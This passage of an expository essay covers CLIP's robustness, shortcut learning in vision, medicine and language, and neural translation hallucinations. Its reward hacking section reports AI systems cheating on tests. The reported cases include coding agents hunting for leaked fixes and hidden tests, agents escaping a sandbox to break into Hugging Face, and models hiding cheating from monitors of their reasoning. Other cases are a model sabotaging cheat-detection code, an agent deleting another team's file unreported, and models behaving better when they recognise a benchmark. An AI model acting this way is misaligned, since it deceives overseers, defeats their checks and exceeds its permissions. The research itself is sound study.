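| ImageNet Sketch, black-and-white drawings | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-R, art and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because a similar network failed on them | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row exaggerates CLIP's advantage, because ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a model closely related to ResNet-101 had misclassified. ImageNet-R covers 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which helps explain how CLIP could score higher there than on ImageNet. CLIP's smaller loss on ObjectNet, 3.9 points compared with 43.6 for ResNet-101, is harder to attribute to the choice of test images.

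Comparing models is more difficult when their ordinary accuracy differs, since a better model usually does better on shifted pictures too. Researchers therefore use a measure called effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted pictures − the accuracy there that ordinary accuracy predicts.

The prediction comes from a line fitted to the scores of many standard models. Recht and colleagues found that accuracy on the re-collected test set was about 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2. A model with 76.2% on ImageNet should score 1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2, or 64.4%. CLIP scored 70.1%, so its effective robustness is 5.7 points. ResNet-101 scored 64.3%, which gives it an effective robustness of about zero.

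CLIP's gains are limited to natural shifts, the differences that arise when people take or draw different pictures. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models on tests that did not involve natural shifts. But Yuille and Liu had worried about changes in viewpoint and background, and CLIP handled these on ObjectNet without the explicit parts and rules of the compositional models they proposed, so their remedy was not necessary for that kind of variation.

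### Varied data or familiar data?

CLIP differed from earlier networks in so many ways that it was unclear which difference explained its success. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes: the amount of training data, the kind of data, the use of captions in training, the use of written descriptions in testing, and the task of matching images to captions.

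Fang and colleagues ran an experiment to isolate the effect of captions on robustness. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, where their owners had added titles, descriptions and tags. The researchers recovered this text for 463,622 training images, then trained one network on the images and text using CLIP's method and another on the same images with ordinary labels. The network trained on text fell roughly on the same line as standard ImageNet models, so captions alone had not made it more robust.

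The researchers also ran the reverse experiment. They took 15 million captioned web images, searched the captions for category names, turned these into plain labels and discarded the text. A network trained on these labels was about as accurate as one trained in CLIP's way. Earlier work had shown that training on a random part of a collection lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which counted against the amount of data and left the kind of data as the remaining explanation for robustness. In their account, captions help only indirectly, by letting researchers train on varied pictures without paying anyone to label them.

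A varied collection of 400 million web images may include sketches, paintings and oddly placed objects, so images meant to be unfamiliar to the classifier may resemble its training data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, checked this with LAION-400M, a public collection used to train open copies of CLIP. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet Sketch, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. A copy of CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches and about 35% of those with no close match.

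The researchers then deleted every training image that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet image did, about 8.3 million in all, and trained the model again. Its accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A standard ImageNet model with the same ordinary accuracy would have scored about 14%, which leaves an effective robustness of roughly 31 points. Close copies of the test pictures therefore explained a small part of the model's robustness.

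The team acknowledged a gap in the procedure. Deleting sketches of dogs that resemble a test sketch of a dog leaves sketches of cats, chairs and trucks, and a network can learn from those how drawings depict objects. A year later, part of the same team closed the gap and reached a different conclusion in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labeled 19,000 images by hand and used most of them to train a program that separates photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions. With it, they found that at least 6.4% of the earlier, supposedly cleaned collection was still renditions.

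They used this program to assemble 57 million images, almost all of them photographs, and trained CLIP on them. The table compares the result with those from two other training sets of the same size. All scores are for test sets from which the team had removed pictures of the wrong type.

| Training images (57 million each) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
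| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions, such as drawings and paintings, when its training data contained none. The proportional loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so the researchers expect it to persist with larger training sets, though OpenAI's original collection was seven times as large as their largest. Models trained on more photographs did, however, need far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them.

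The 2024 result corrects the 2023 one on art and sketches, where CLIP's robustness depended heavily on whether its training data included that style. The finding by Fang and colleagues that the kind of data matters most still stands, but "varied" training data has to include the styles that the model will be used on.

On the photographs in ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and the re-collected ImageNet, however, the model trained only on photographs was as robust as ordinary CLIP. It may have learned something general about objects from a wide range of photographs, or its 57 million web photographs may already have included plenty of overturned chairs and cluttered kitchens. The experiment sorted pictures by style, not viewpoint, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

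Larger image collections are not neutral samples of the visible world either. In 2024, Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He trained neural networks to identify which of several large, varied modern collections an image came from, much as Torralba and Efros had done with smaller ones. The networks were highly accurate, so each collection still has recognizable characteristics, though this result alone does not show how much accuracy a model trained on one collection would lose on another.

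### Failures that remain

CLIP still does poorly on some pictures that a child finds easy. It read 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, compared with 99.75% for people, and OpenAI attributed this to poor generalization to images its training data did not cover. The small networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on such digits in 2013 got more than 98% right. Scale alone has not fixed the problem. LAION's *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP* reports 71.6% on the same digits for a larger open version of CLIP, slightly below the 72.9% for the next smaller model. The larger model did better than the smaller one on ObjectNet, 73.0% to 69.7%, but still scored 7 points lower there than on ImageNet.

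More recent models do better, though unevenly. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models that combine images and text, from OpenAI's CLIP to the newer SigLIP2. SigLIP2 held up best in nearly all the classification tests. Adversarial training, a defense against deliberately altered images, made CLIP less robust on difficult natural pictures. The versions of CLIP trained this way got only 34% right on ImageNet-A, where people get about 90%.

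ImageNet-A was the only one of these difficult sets made entirely of ordinary photographs. For another, Jia and colleagues steered an image generator toward scenes that fool classifiers, such as green dogs in clothes stretching on a foggy day. CLIP classified just 38% of these pictures correctly, though it had only ten kinds of animal to choose from. A search procedure picked the scenes for their difficulty, so that figure doesn't measure how often CLIP fails in normal use. The set is closer to the worst-case test that Yuille and Liu asked for. Accuracy also dropped when the models had to answer questions about difficult pictures, though less for SigLIP2.

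Robustness can also decline when someone adapts a general model to a particular job, as developers often do for medical scans or wildlife cameras. The CLIP paper measured this on everyday photographs. Fitting a new classifier to CLIP's internal features using ImageNet's labeled training pictures raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but lowered it by 3.8 points on ObjectNet and 2.8 on sketches. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that retraining CLIP models on ImageNet also reduced their robustness, although they stayed more robust than networks trained on ImageNet from the start.

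In both cases, a developer who tested only on ImageNet would have seen an improvement and missed the loss on other pictures. A hospital that retrains a model on its own scans and tests it only on more of them could likewise see better results without noticing that the model had become worse on scans from other hospitals, which may have different scanners and patients.

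## Right answers for the wrong reasons, from image backgrounds to gamed rewards

A hospital that tests a model only on its own scans can miss another fault. The model may be relying on a shortcut, some cue other than the patients' lungs that happens to correlate with the right answer. Since the early 1990s, critics have told stories about neural networks that use shortcuts. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, now study a closely related problem, in which a system earns a high score without doing the work its designers wanted.

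Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of cows and camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A model that classifies by the ground alone will get 95% of similar photographs right. If someone swaps the backgrounds, so that 95% of the cows stand on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, it will get 5% right.

A second model uses only the animal's shape and is right 90% of the time on both tests, so it scores lower than the first model on the ordinary one. Using both cues does not help. If their errors are independent, the best rule weights each cue by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which gives ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 for the ground and ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.2 for the shape. The combined model therefore follows the ground whenever the cues disagree, and gives the same answers as a model that uses the ground alone. Training for accuracy favors the shape only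 once the model reads it correctly more than 95% of the time.

Real networks behave much like this. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe networks that fail to recognize a cow on a beach, and one that captioned an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. They argue that such a network does generalize, but in a direction nobody intended. A test set from the same source as the training set cannot reveal this, because the shortcut works there too.

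### The network that learned the weather

The most famous example of a network learning a shortcut is probably fictional. In the usual story, the US Army trained a network to find tanks hidden among trees. It did well on photographs it had never seen, then failed completely on a new batch. Someone noticed that the photographer had taken the tank pictures in one kind of weather and the pictures of empty woods in another. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart told the story in 1992 to argue that a network will generalize as people do only if it shares the human brain's design and upbringing. They called the story a legend, but Hubert Dreyfus left out that word when he told it in a book published the same year.

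*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of the tank story and finds no original source for any of them. Depending on the version, the tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, the pictures come from satellites, aircraft or the ground, and the network relies on clouds, shadows, the time of day or a difference in how a laboratory developed the film. The story probably began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In 2013 he recalled hearing a talk on a tank-detecting network at a meeting in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, and suggesting from the audience that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones.

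Nobody seems to have confirmed his suggestion. The talk may have concerned a project by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a paper on detecting tanks in aerial photographs in 1964. They mention no such failure, and the project's reports describe a processing step that removes overall brightness. The Army then classified the final reports, so nobody could contradict the rumor.

In a similar story, a network told wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture. The story leaves out that the network's makers deliberately trained a bad classifier to find out whether people would spot the problem. "The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend" concludes that biased training data is a real problem but that the tank story exaggerates it. For example, developers now routinely vary the brightness of training pictures, which makes the failure in the tank story unlikely.

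The story also gives the impression that only neural networks are at risk. When it came up in an online discussion in 1994, the computer scientist Fernando Pereira replied that the concern applies to any decision model trained from data. The best-documented real case supports him, because the program that relied on the shortcut used hand-built features.

### A tag on the horse pictures

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two programs on PASCAL, one of the photo collections that Torralba and Efros had examined. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer without seeing them (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

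The older program was a Fisher vector classifier, which combines SIFT features with a linear support vector machine. The newer one was a neural network. Their average precision on horses was almost equal, at 80.5% for the older program and 81.6% for the network.

To find out which parts of a picture produced these results, the researchers traced each score backward. Their method divides the final score for "horse" among the units that contributed to it, then divides each unit's share among the units below, until every pixel has a share. The shares add up to the score:

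R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x),

where f(x) is the score for picture x and R₁ to R_d are the shares of its d pixels.

On some horse pictures, the older program's score came mainly from the lower left corner, which held a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one. When the researchers cut the tag out, the program's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the network's barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the program changed its answer from car to horse. The collection has only 9,963 pictures, yet researchers had used it for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

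The same program recognized boats by the water beneath them, and called a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane. The network relied on the boat's outline, but it used a shortcut for aeroplanes. It accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had filled the gaps at the edges by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures this filling was usually plain blue, and the network treated it as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers missed this when they checked the pixel maps by eye, and found it only after software sorted the maps into groups.

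The comparison was uneven because the network had learned from far more pictures before it was trained on PASCAL. But the older program's expert design clearly did not keep it from relying on the tag. SIFT describes the edges of a tag as readily as those of a horse, and the support vector machine gave weight to whatever predicted the label.

### Texture, hospitals and a distracting sentence

Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks recognize objects by shape or by texture. They used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to make images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Counting only answers that matched one of the two cues, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, chose it 22% of the time. The researchers then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles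 of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. This showed that the same kind of network could learn to use shape, but that training on ordinary photographs rarely required it.

Texture is a less clear-cut shortcut than the tag, since elephant skin is part of an elephant. The older vision systems were hardly better in this respect, because they summarized measurements of small patches and kept only a rough record of where each patch was in the picture.

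Medical images gave critics a more serious example. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Given a random pair of scans, one with pneumonia and one without, the network ranked the pneumonia scan higher 93% of the time on new scans from the same two systems, and 82% of the time on scans from a third. About a third of the scans from one training hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, so ranking patients by hospital alone would have scored 86%. Networks could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly. One clue, as Geirhos and colleagues describe, was a metal token that staff placed on the patient during the scan.

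Alex DeGrave and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in networks that detected COVID-19. Developers in a hurry had often taken scans of infected patients from one collection and scans of uninfected patients from another, so the networks could use any difference between the collections as a cue. By the same measure, performance fell from above 99% on scans from the original sources to below 80% on scans from elsewhere. The networks had relied partly on text markers in the images and on how the patients' shoulders were positioned. These failures differ from the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar photographs because clearer scans or a wider range of patients would not have helped as long as the label still correlated with the source.

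In language, Robin Jia and Percy Liang (2017) tested 16 published systems that answered questions about a paragraph of text. They added one sentence to each paragraph that resembled the question but did not answer it. For a question about which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the added sentence named a different quarterback with jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The systems' average score fell from 75% to 36%, while people's scores fell by only about 13 points. The systems had apparently learned to look for a name near words like those in the question, which had usually given the right answer. The one system that used hand-built features with a simple classifier also lost more than half its score.

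BERT was much larger than these systems but had the same fault. Geirhos and colleagues describe a test in which it had to choose the statement that makes an argument work. BERT did well partly by checking for words such as "not", and it did no better than guessing once researchers rebalanced the test so that those words no longer predicted the answer.

Experiments in vision, medicine and language confirmed the objection that networks rely on shortcuts. But this was a weak argument for the older methods. When researchers compared networks with programs that used hand-built features, those programs had the same fault, and sometimes had it worse.

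### From wrong cues to wrong goals

Relying on the wrong cue can lead a classifier to give a wrong label, but it can lead an agent, a program that chooses a series of actions, to take many skillful steps toward the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often avoided every obstacle but ran past the coin to the end of the level.

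Alignment researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something that merely coincided with the intended goal during training. The CoinRun agent learned to head for the end of the level instead of the coin, much as an image classifier can learn to rely on grass instead of the cow. The reward was correct, since the agent earned points only for the coin, but nothing in the training levels distinguished the two goals.

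In reward hacking, a system scores well by exploiting a loophole in the measure, without doing what the designers intended. Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that learned to pause Tetris forever so that it could not lose. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a more elaborate case in a network that far outscored people at an Atari pinball game. The network ignored the flippers and steered the ball through a scoring switch again and again by nudging the table, always gently enough to avoid the penalty for tilting. On a real machine, a few strong nudges would probably have ended the game.

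The two failures need different remedies. Putting the coin in random places during training would teach the CoinRun agent the right goal. Training the pinball agent on more varied games would only make it better at nudging, because nudging was not a mistake under its training rules. Its designers would have to change the scoring.

### Language models that look up the answer

Many developers train language models on programming problems from real software projects and reward a model when its code passes automatic tests. A model can pass the tests by solving the problem or by finding the answer on the computer. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading coding models problems they had not seen, in an environment where they could not find the answer. Nearly every model looked for it anyway. Some searched the project's history for the published fix, some inspected the files that store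 that history, and some searched the whole disk for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems.

Outside testers have seen similar behavior in other settings. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites 2025 reports by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news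 site InternetUA, cites this break-in as a prominent example of reward hacking.

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as improving a stand-in for the real aim by exploiting shortcuts. As with the horse pictures, two strategies earn the same score in training, and one of them is easier. Blocking a single cue tends to work poorly in both cases. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring program at Amazon that favored men and that, without applicants' names, still inferred their sex from the names of women's colleges.

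The main difference is that a capable model may represent the shortcut as distinct from the intended solution. The Fisher vector program had no internal distinction between "there is a horse here" and "there is a tag here", whereas a language model can write in its reasoning that it is about to bypass the tests, and then do so. Gui doubts that this means much, and regards the search for leaked answers as a habit picked up in training environments that did leak them. This view is in the spirit of a rule Geirhos and colleagues adapted from animal psychology, which warns against crediting a machine with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its behavior. A habit could explain why models search a disk, but it explains less well why some of them conceal what they have done.

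Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a model in training often wrote out its plans to cheat. When they penalized it for writing such plans, it eventually learned to cheat without mentioning them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a later training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and did not contribute to any product.

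The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, the features of solutions that usually indicate cheating became 26% more common, while words about cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the first figure tracks the amount of cheating, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled, from 11.2 to about 46 (1.26 × 36.4). Anyone monitoring the model by searching for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

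Training gave lower scores to reasoning that mentioned shortcuts, so such reasoning became rarer, as any penalized behavior would. This can happen without any intent to deceive, but for the model's supervisors the effect is the same as concealment.

Reward hacking can also spread to other behavior, whereas an image classifier that mistakes blue borders for aeroplanes does not become worse at recognizing dogs as a result. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to fake good behavior to hide other aims. When the researchers asked it to write code to detect cheating, it deliberately weakened the code in 12% of trials. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) treats such findings as evidence that reward hacking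 can grow into more severe problems.

When MacDiarmid and colleagues added a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared. The model took the same actions in both cases, but with the added line they no longer broke the rules. That difference evidently changed the effect of the training, and the classifiers had no way to represent it.

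### Whether larger models take fewer shortcuts

Image models' reliance on texture has fallen more than Geirhos and colleagues suggested in 2020, when they wrote that shortcuts were "by no means disappearing" as datasets grew by orders of magnitude. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google (2023) built an image model with 22 billion weights and trained its basic version on about four billion pictures. When shape and texture conflicted, it classified images by shape up to 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people and 22% for ResNet-50.

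The cow and camel example suggests how a larger model can lose a shortcut by becoming good enough at the real task, even if the training data stays biased. A model that reads the animal's shape correctly 99% of the time gives the shape a weight of ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6, compared with 2.9 for the ground. It therefore follows the shape whenever the two disagree, and scores 99% on both tests.

By the same reasoning, a model will keep using any cue that is more reliable than its own judgment. On a hard programming problem, a leaked answer is more reliable than almost any model's own attempt, which fits Gui's finding that the searches clustered on the hardest problems. Scale should therefore remove the cruder shortcuts first and leave those on the hardest tasks, where people also find the work most difficult to check. Scale would help less with the COVID-19 scans, because the source of a scan predicted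 the label almost perfectly, and no improvement in reading lungs would have outweighed that.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in simple grid worlds that safety researchers had designed for earlier kinds of agents. Even without training on these tasks, the models earned high visible rewards while doing poorly on a hidden measure of safety, and further training by reward did not correct this. The paper concludes that the problem comes from having capable models pursue imperfect measures. Deng and colleagues had more success on mathematics problems. They restricted the directions in which training could change a model's weights, which delayed the shortcuts but did not eliminate them.

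The newest commercial models show that developers can reduce reward hacking a great deal. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested 20 models for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and published the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

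| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| SpaceXAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Two models from the same company differ almost eightfold, and all six come from large, well-funded developers. Differences this wide probably come more from how each model was trained than from its size alone.

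The rates also depend heavily on the test. A researcher who writes as peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on a different set of tasks, though Gray Swan found the two models equal. In one environment built to tempt models into a shortcut, Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%.

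This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, low scores on such tests could partly reflect a model's ability to recognize them. Some of the cheating was easy to miss. Fable 5.2's descriptions of several of its solutions seemed honest, so peralice at first thought the automatic graders had wrongly marked those solutions as cheating. On closer inspection, the numbers in the descriptions did not match those in the code.

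## Neural machine translation that reads well and says the wrong thing

Like a coding model's misleading account of its own work, a neural translation can be convincing but wrong. It can be natural and grammatical yet mean something different from the original, and most people who need a translation cannot read the original to check. The experts displaced by neural translation had built rule-based and phrase-based systems, and a leading developer of phrase-based translation gave one of the clearest warnings about this problem.

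### Adequacy, fluency and BLEU

Adequacy is how well a translation keeps the meaning of the source, and fluency is how well it reads. Suppose a French sentence means "The dog is sleeping on the rug". The translation "The cat is sleeping on the rug" is fluent but wrong, while "Dog he sleep on rug" keeps the meaning but reads badly.

Evaluators have long scored how well a translation reads separately from how accurately it conveys the original. The psychologist John Carroll had people rate Russian-to-English translations for intelligibility and fidelity for the 1966 ALPAC report, after which the US government cut most of its funding for machine translation. ARPA, a US defense research agency, called these measures fluency and adequacy when it tested translation systems in the early 1990s.

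Human ratings are slow and expensive, so when neural networks replaced earlier translation methods, researchers mostly relied on an automatic score called BLEU. It scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on how many of its short word sequences also appear in a human translation of the same text, with a penalty for output that is too short. Because BLEU is a single number, it cannot show whether a system lost points on meaning or on style.

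### The warning from phrase-based translation

Experts in rule-based translation objected to statistical methods long before translation systems used neural networks. In 1988 an anonymous reviewer of an early IBM paper on statistical translation wrote that "the crude force of computers is not science". The reviewer was objecting to the method and did not predict any particular kind of error.

Philipp Koehn, who had led the development of Moses, the standard free toolkit for phrase-based translation, wrote *The State of Neural Machine Translation (NMT)*, apparently in late 2016, for a company that built translation systems for businesses. He called neural translation promising but thought claims of near-human quality were misleading. He described some of its errors as capricious, because the output could look good in context but have little to do with the source sentence. He thought developers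 had some hope of tracing a bad translation to its cause in a phrase-based system, but little hope of doing so in a neural one.

Koehn expected researchers to solve most of these problems to some degree within one to three years. His objection was therefore about the reliability tail, and he made it before anyone had carefully measured the failure.

### Why the older systems failed visibly

A phrase-based translator tracks which source words it has translated and finishes only when none are left. It normally copies a word unchanged if the word is missing from its phrase table. A German word in an English sentence is ugly, but the reader can see that something went wrong.

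A neural translator has no such checklist. It assigns a probability to a translation y₁, y₂, …, yₙ of a source sentence x by multiplying the probabilities of its successive pieces:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x).

The formula does not require every source word to have a counterpart in the translation. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) point out in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* that a neural translation system is in effect a language model of the target language that also receives a representation of the source. When the source is unlike the training data, this representation may be of little use. The system then predicts each word mainly from the words it has already written, and can produce a fluent sentence about something else.

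Neural translators split unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, so they rarely have to leave a word untranslated. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) gives the example of a German sentence about police closing in on a man. Its verb, "einkesselte", did not appear in the training data. The phrase-based system left the verb untranslated, while the neural system wrote that police "stabbed" him.

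### Six challenges, tested against the older method

Koehn and Rebecca Knowles compared the two methods under the conditions Koehn had worried about. They trained a neural system and a phrase-based system on each of five collections of German and English text: law, medicine, computing, the Koran and film subtitles. They then tested every system on all five kinds of text. The table shows how the systems translated "Schaue um dich herum", a line from the subtitles that means "Look around you".

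| Training text | Neural translation | Phrase-based translation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Sughum gravecorn. | In order to implement dich Schaue. |
| Medicine | EMEA / MB / 049 / 01-EN-Final Work progamme for 2002 | Schaue by dich around. |
| Computing | Switches to paused. | To Schaue by itself. |
| Koran | Take heed of your own souls. | And you see. |
| Subtitles | Look around you. | Look around you. |

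Three of the four bad phrase-based translations contain German words, while the neural system's "Take heed of your own souls" would fool anyone who could not read the original. The contrast is not perfect, since the neural system's "Sughum gravecorn" is not English and the phrase-based system's "And you see" gives no sign of trouble. Koehn and Knowles warned that "hallucinated content" would mislead people who use machine translation to get the gist of a text. Their use of "hallucinated" is an early one in machine translation and may be the first. Katherine Lee and colleagues used the term in the title of a paper a year later, and people now also use it for chatbots' false statements.

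The neural systems scored lower than the phrase-based ones on almost every unfamiliar kind of text. The neural system trained on medical text scored 3.9 BLEU on legal text, against 10.2 for the phrase-based one. On medical text, the same two systems scored 39.4 and 43.5. Neither was usable for contracts, so the phrase-based system's advantage was mainly that its failures were easier to notice. The five kinds of text also differed from each other much more than, say, news and parliamentary speeches do.

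Neural systems needed more data as well. When trained on 1/1024 of an English–Spanish collection, about 0.4 million English words, the neural system scored 1.6 and the phrase-based one 16.4. The neural system led by 25.7 to 24.7 with 24 million words, and by 31.1 to 28.4 with all 386 million. An extra language model built from two billion words raised the phrase-based system's score to only 30.4.

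Spanish translations of "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" show how the neural system's errors changed as its training data grew. With the least data, it produced fluent Spanish about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. With 1/64 of the data, it produced a Syrian strategy to counter Obama's re-election, and with 1/32 it got the sentence right. The Syrian version is far closer to the original than the first, but more dangerous because a reader would find it plausible.

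Koehn and Knowles also found that neural translation left out parts of the source text. They compared two German–English systems with identical BLEU scores of 34.5. Of 64,379 source words, the neural system dropped an estimated 3,769 (5.9%) and the phrase-based system 2,274 (3.5%). An omission in a smooth sentence is harder to spot than a leftover German word. On sentences of 80 or more word pieces, neural translations were only 86% as long as they should have been.

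Another experiment showed that the translations to which a network assigns the highest probability are not always its best. A translation system cannot examine every possible sentence, so it keeps a limited number of promising partial translations and extends them. Keeping more of them usually improves phrase-based translation, but beyond a certain point it almost always made neural translation worse, mainly because the sentences became too short.

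The neural system correctly translated 60.1% of the words it had never seen, compared with 53.2% for the phrase-based system, even though many researchers believed that neural systems were especially bad at rare words. Many of the unseen words were names that only needed copying.

### Equal scores, different errors

Müller and colleagues repeated the comparison two years later with the transformer, a newer network design. They trained German–English systems on medical text and tested them on the other four kinds. The neural system had caught up on unfamiliar text, with an average BLEU score of 11.7 against 11.8 for the phrase-based system. On medical text, it scored 61.5 against 58.4.

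The lead author, Mathias Müller, then rated 100 sentences of each kind without knowing which system had produced them. He judged adequacy by comparing the translation with the source, and fluency from the translation alone. On unfamiliar text, 35% of the neural translations were inadequate but at least partly fluent, compared with 4% of the phrase-based ones. The two systems therefore failed in very different ways despite having the same average score. Only one person rated the small sample, and he put 2% of the human translations in the same category, but the 31-point gap is too large for these limitations to explain.

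The phrase-based system was also unreliable. Müller and colleagues report that 57% of its translations were inadequate, whether fluent or not, compared with 84% of the neural system's, apparently on the two hardest kinds of text. They tried several remedies. The best, which trained the network to reconstruct the source sentence from its own translation, reduced the share of fluent but inadequate output only from 35% to 29%.

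### What causes the fluent errors

Lee and colleagues found that inserting a single word at the start of a sentence could make a neural translator produce an unrelated translation. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that this happens with sentences the network has memorized. They trained ten networks on different random parts of the same data and measured how much better each sentence was translated by networks that had trained on it than by those that had not. A large difference meant that the networks trained on the sentence had memorized it instead of learning a general pattern.

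Researchers put 30 common words, one at a time, in front of each of the 100 most memorized sentences and 100 others. The model hallucinated on 51 of the memorized sentences and one of the others. With a cruder measure of memorization, based on exact matches, the counts were much closer, at 8 and 4.

Raunak and colleagues tested a different explanation for hallucinations on unaltered sentences, namely bad training data. Programs that collect translated sentences from the web sometimes pair a sentence with the wrong translation. The researchers added 21,000 mismatched pairs to 160,000 good ones. In one version, the mismatched pairs used only 21 English sentences, each given as the translation of a thousand different, unrelated German sentences.

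The network trained on this mixture hallucinated on 9 of 21 unseen test sentences, and eight of its outputs were exact copies of English sentences from the training data. A network trained without the bad pairs did not hallucinate on any. The first network scored 33.3 BLEU on the ordinary test and the second scored 33.7, so a developer who looked only at BLEU would hardly have noticed a difference between them.

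The fault can also spread between systems, because developers often use one translation system's output to train the next. Raunak and colleagues used a network trained on the mismatched data to translate a million sentences for this purpose, and an automatic check flagged 7,280 likely hallucinations.

Copying does not explain every case. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) found 44 distinct translations with no connection to the source, all from a system trained on news and similar text. Only four were exact copies of training sentences, though the rest contained long stretches that were common in the training data.

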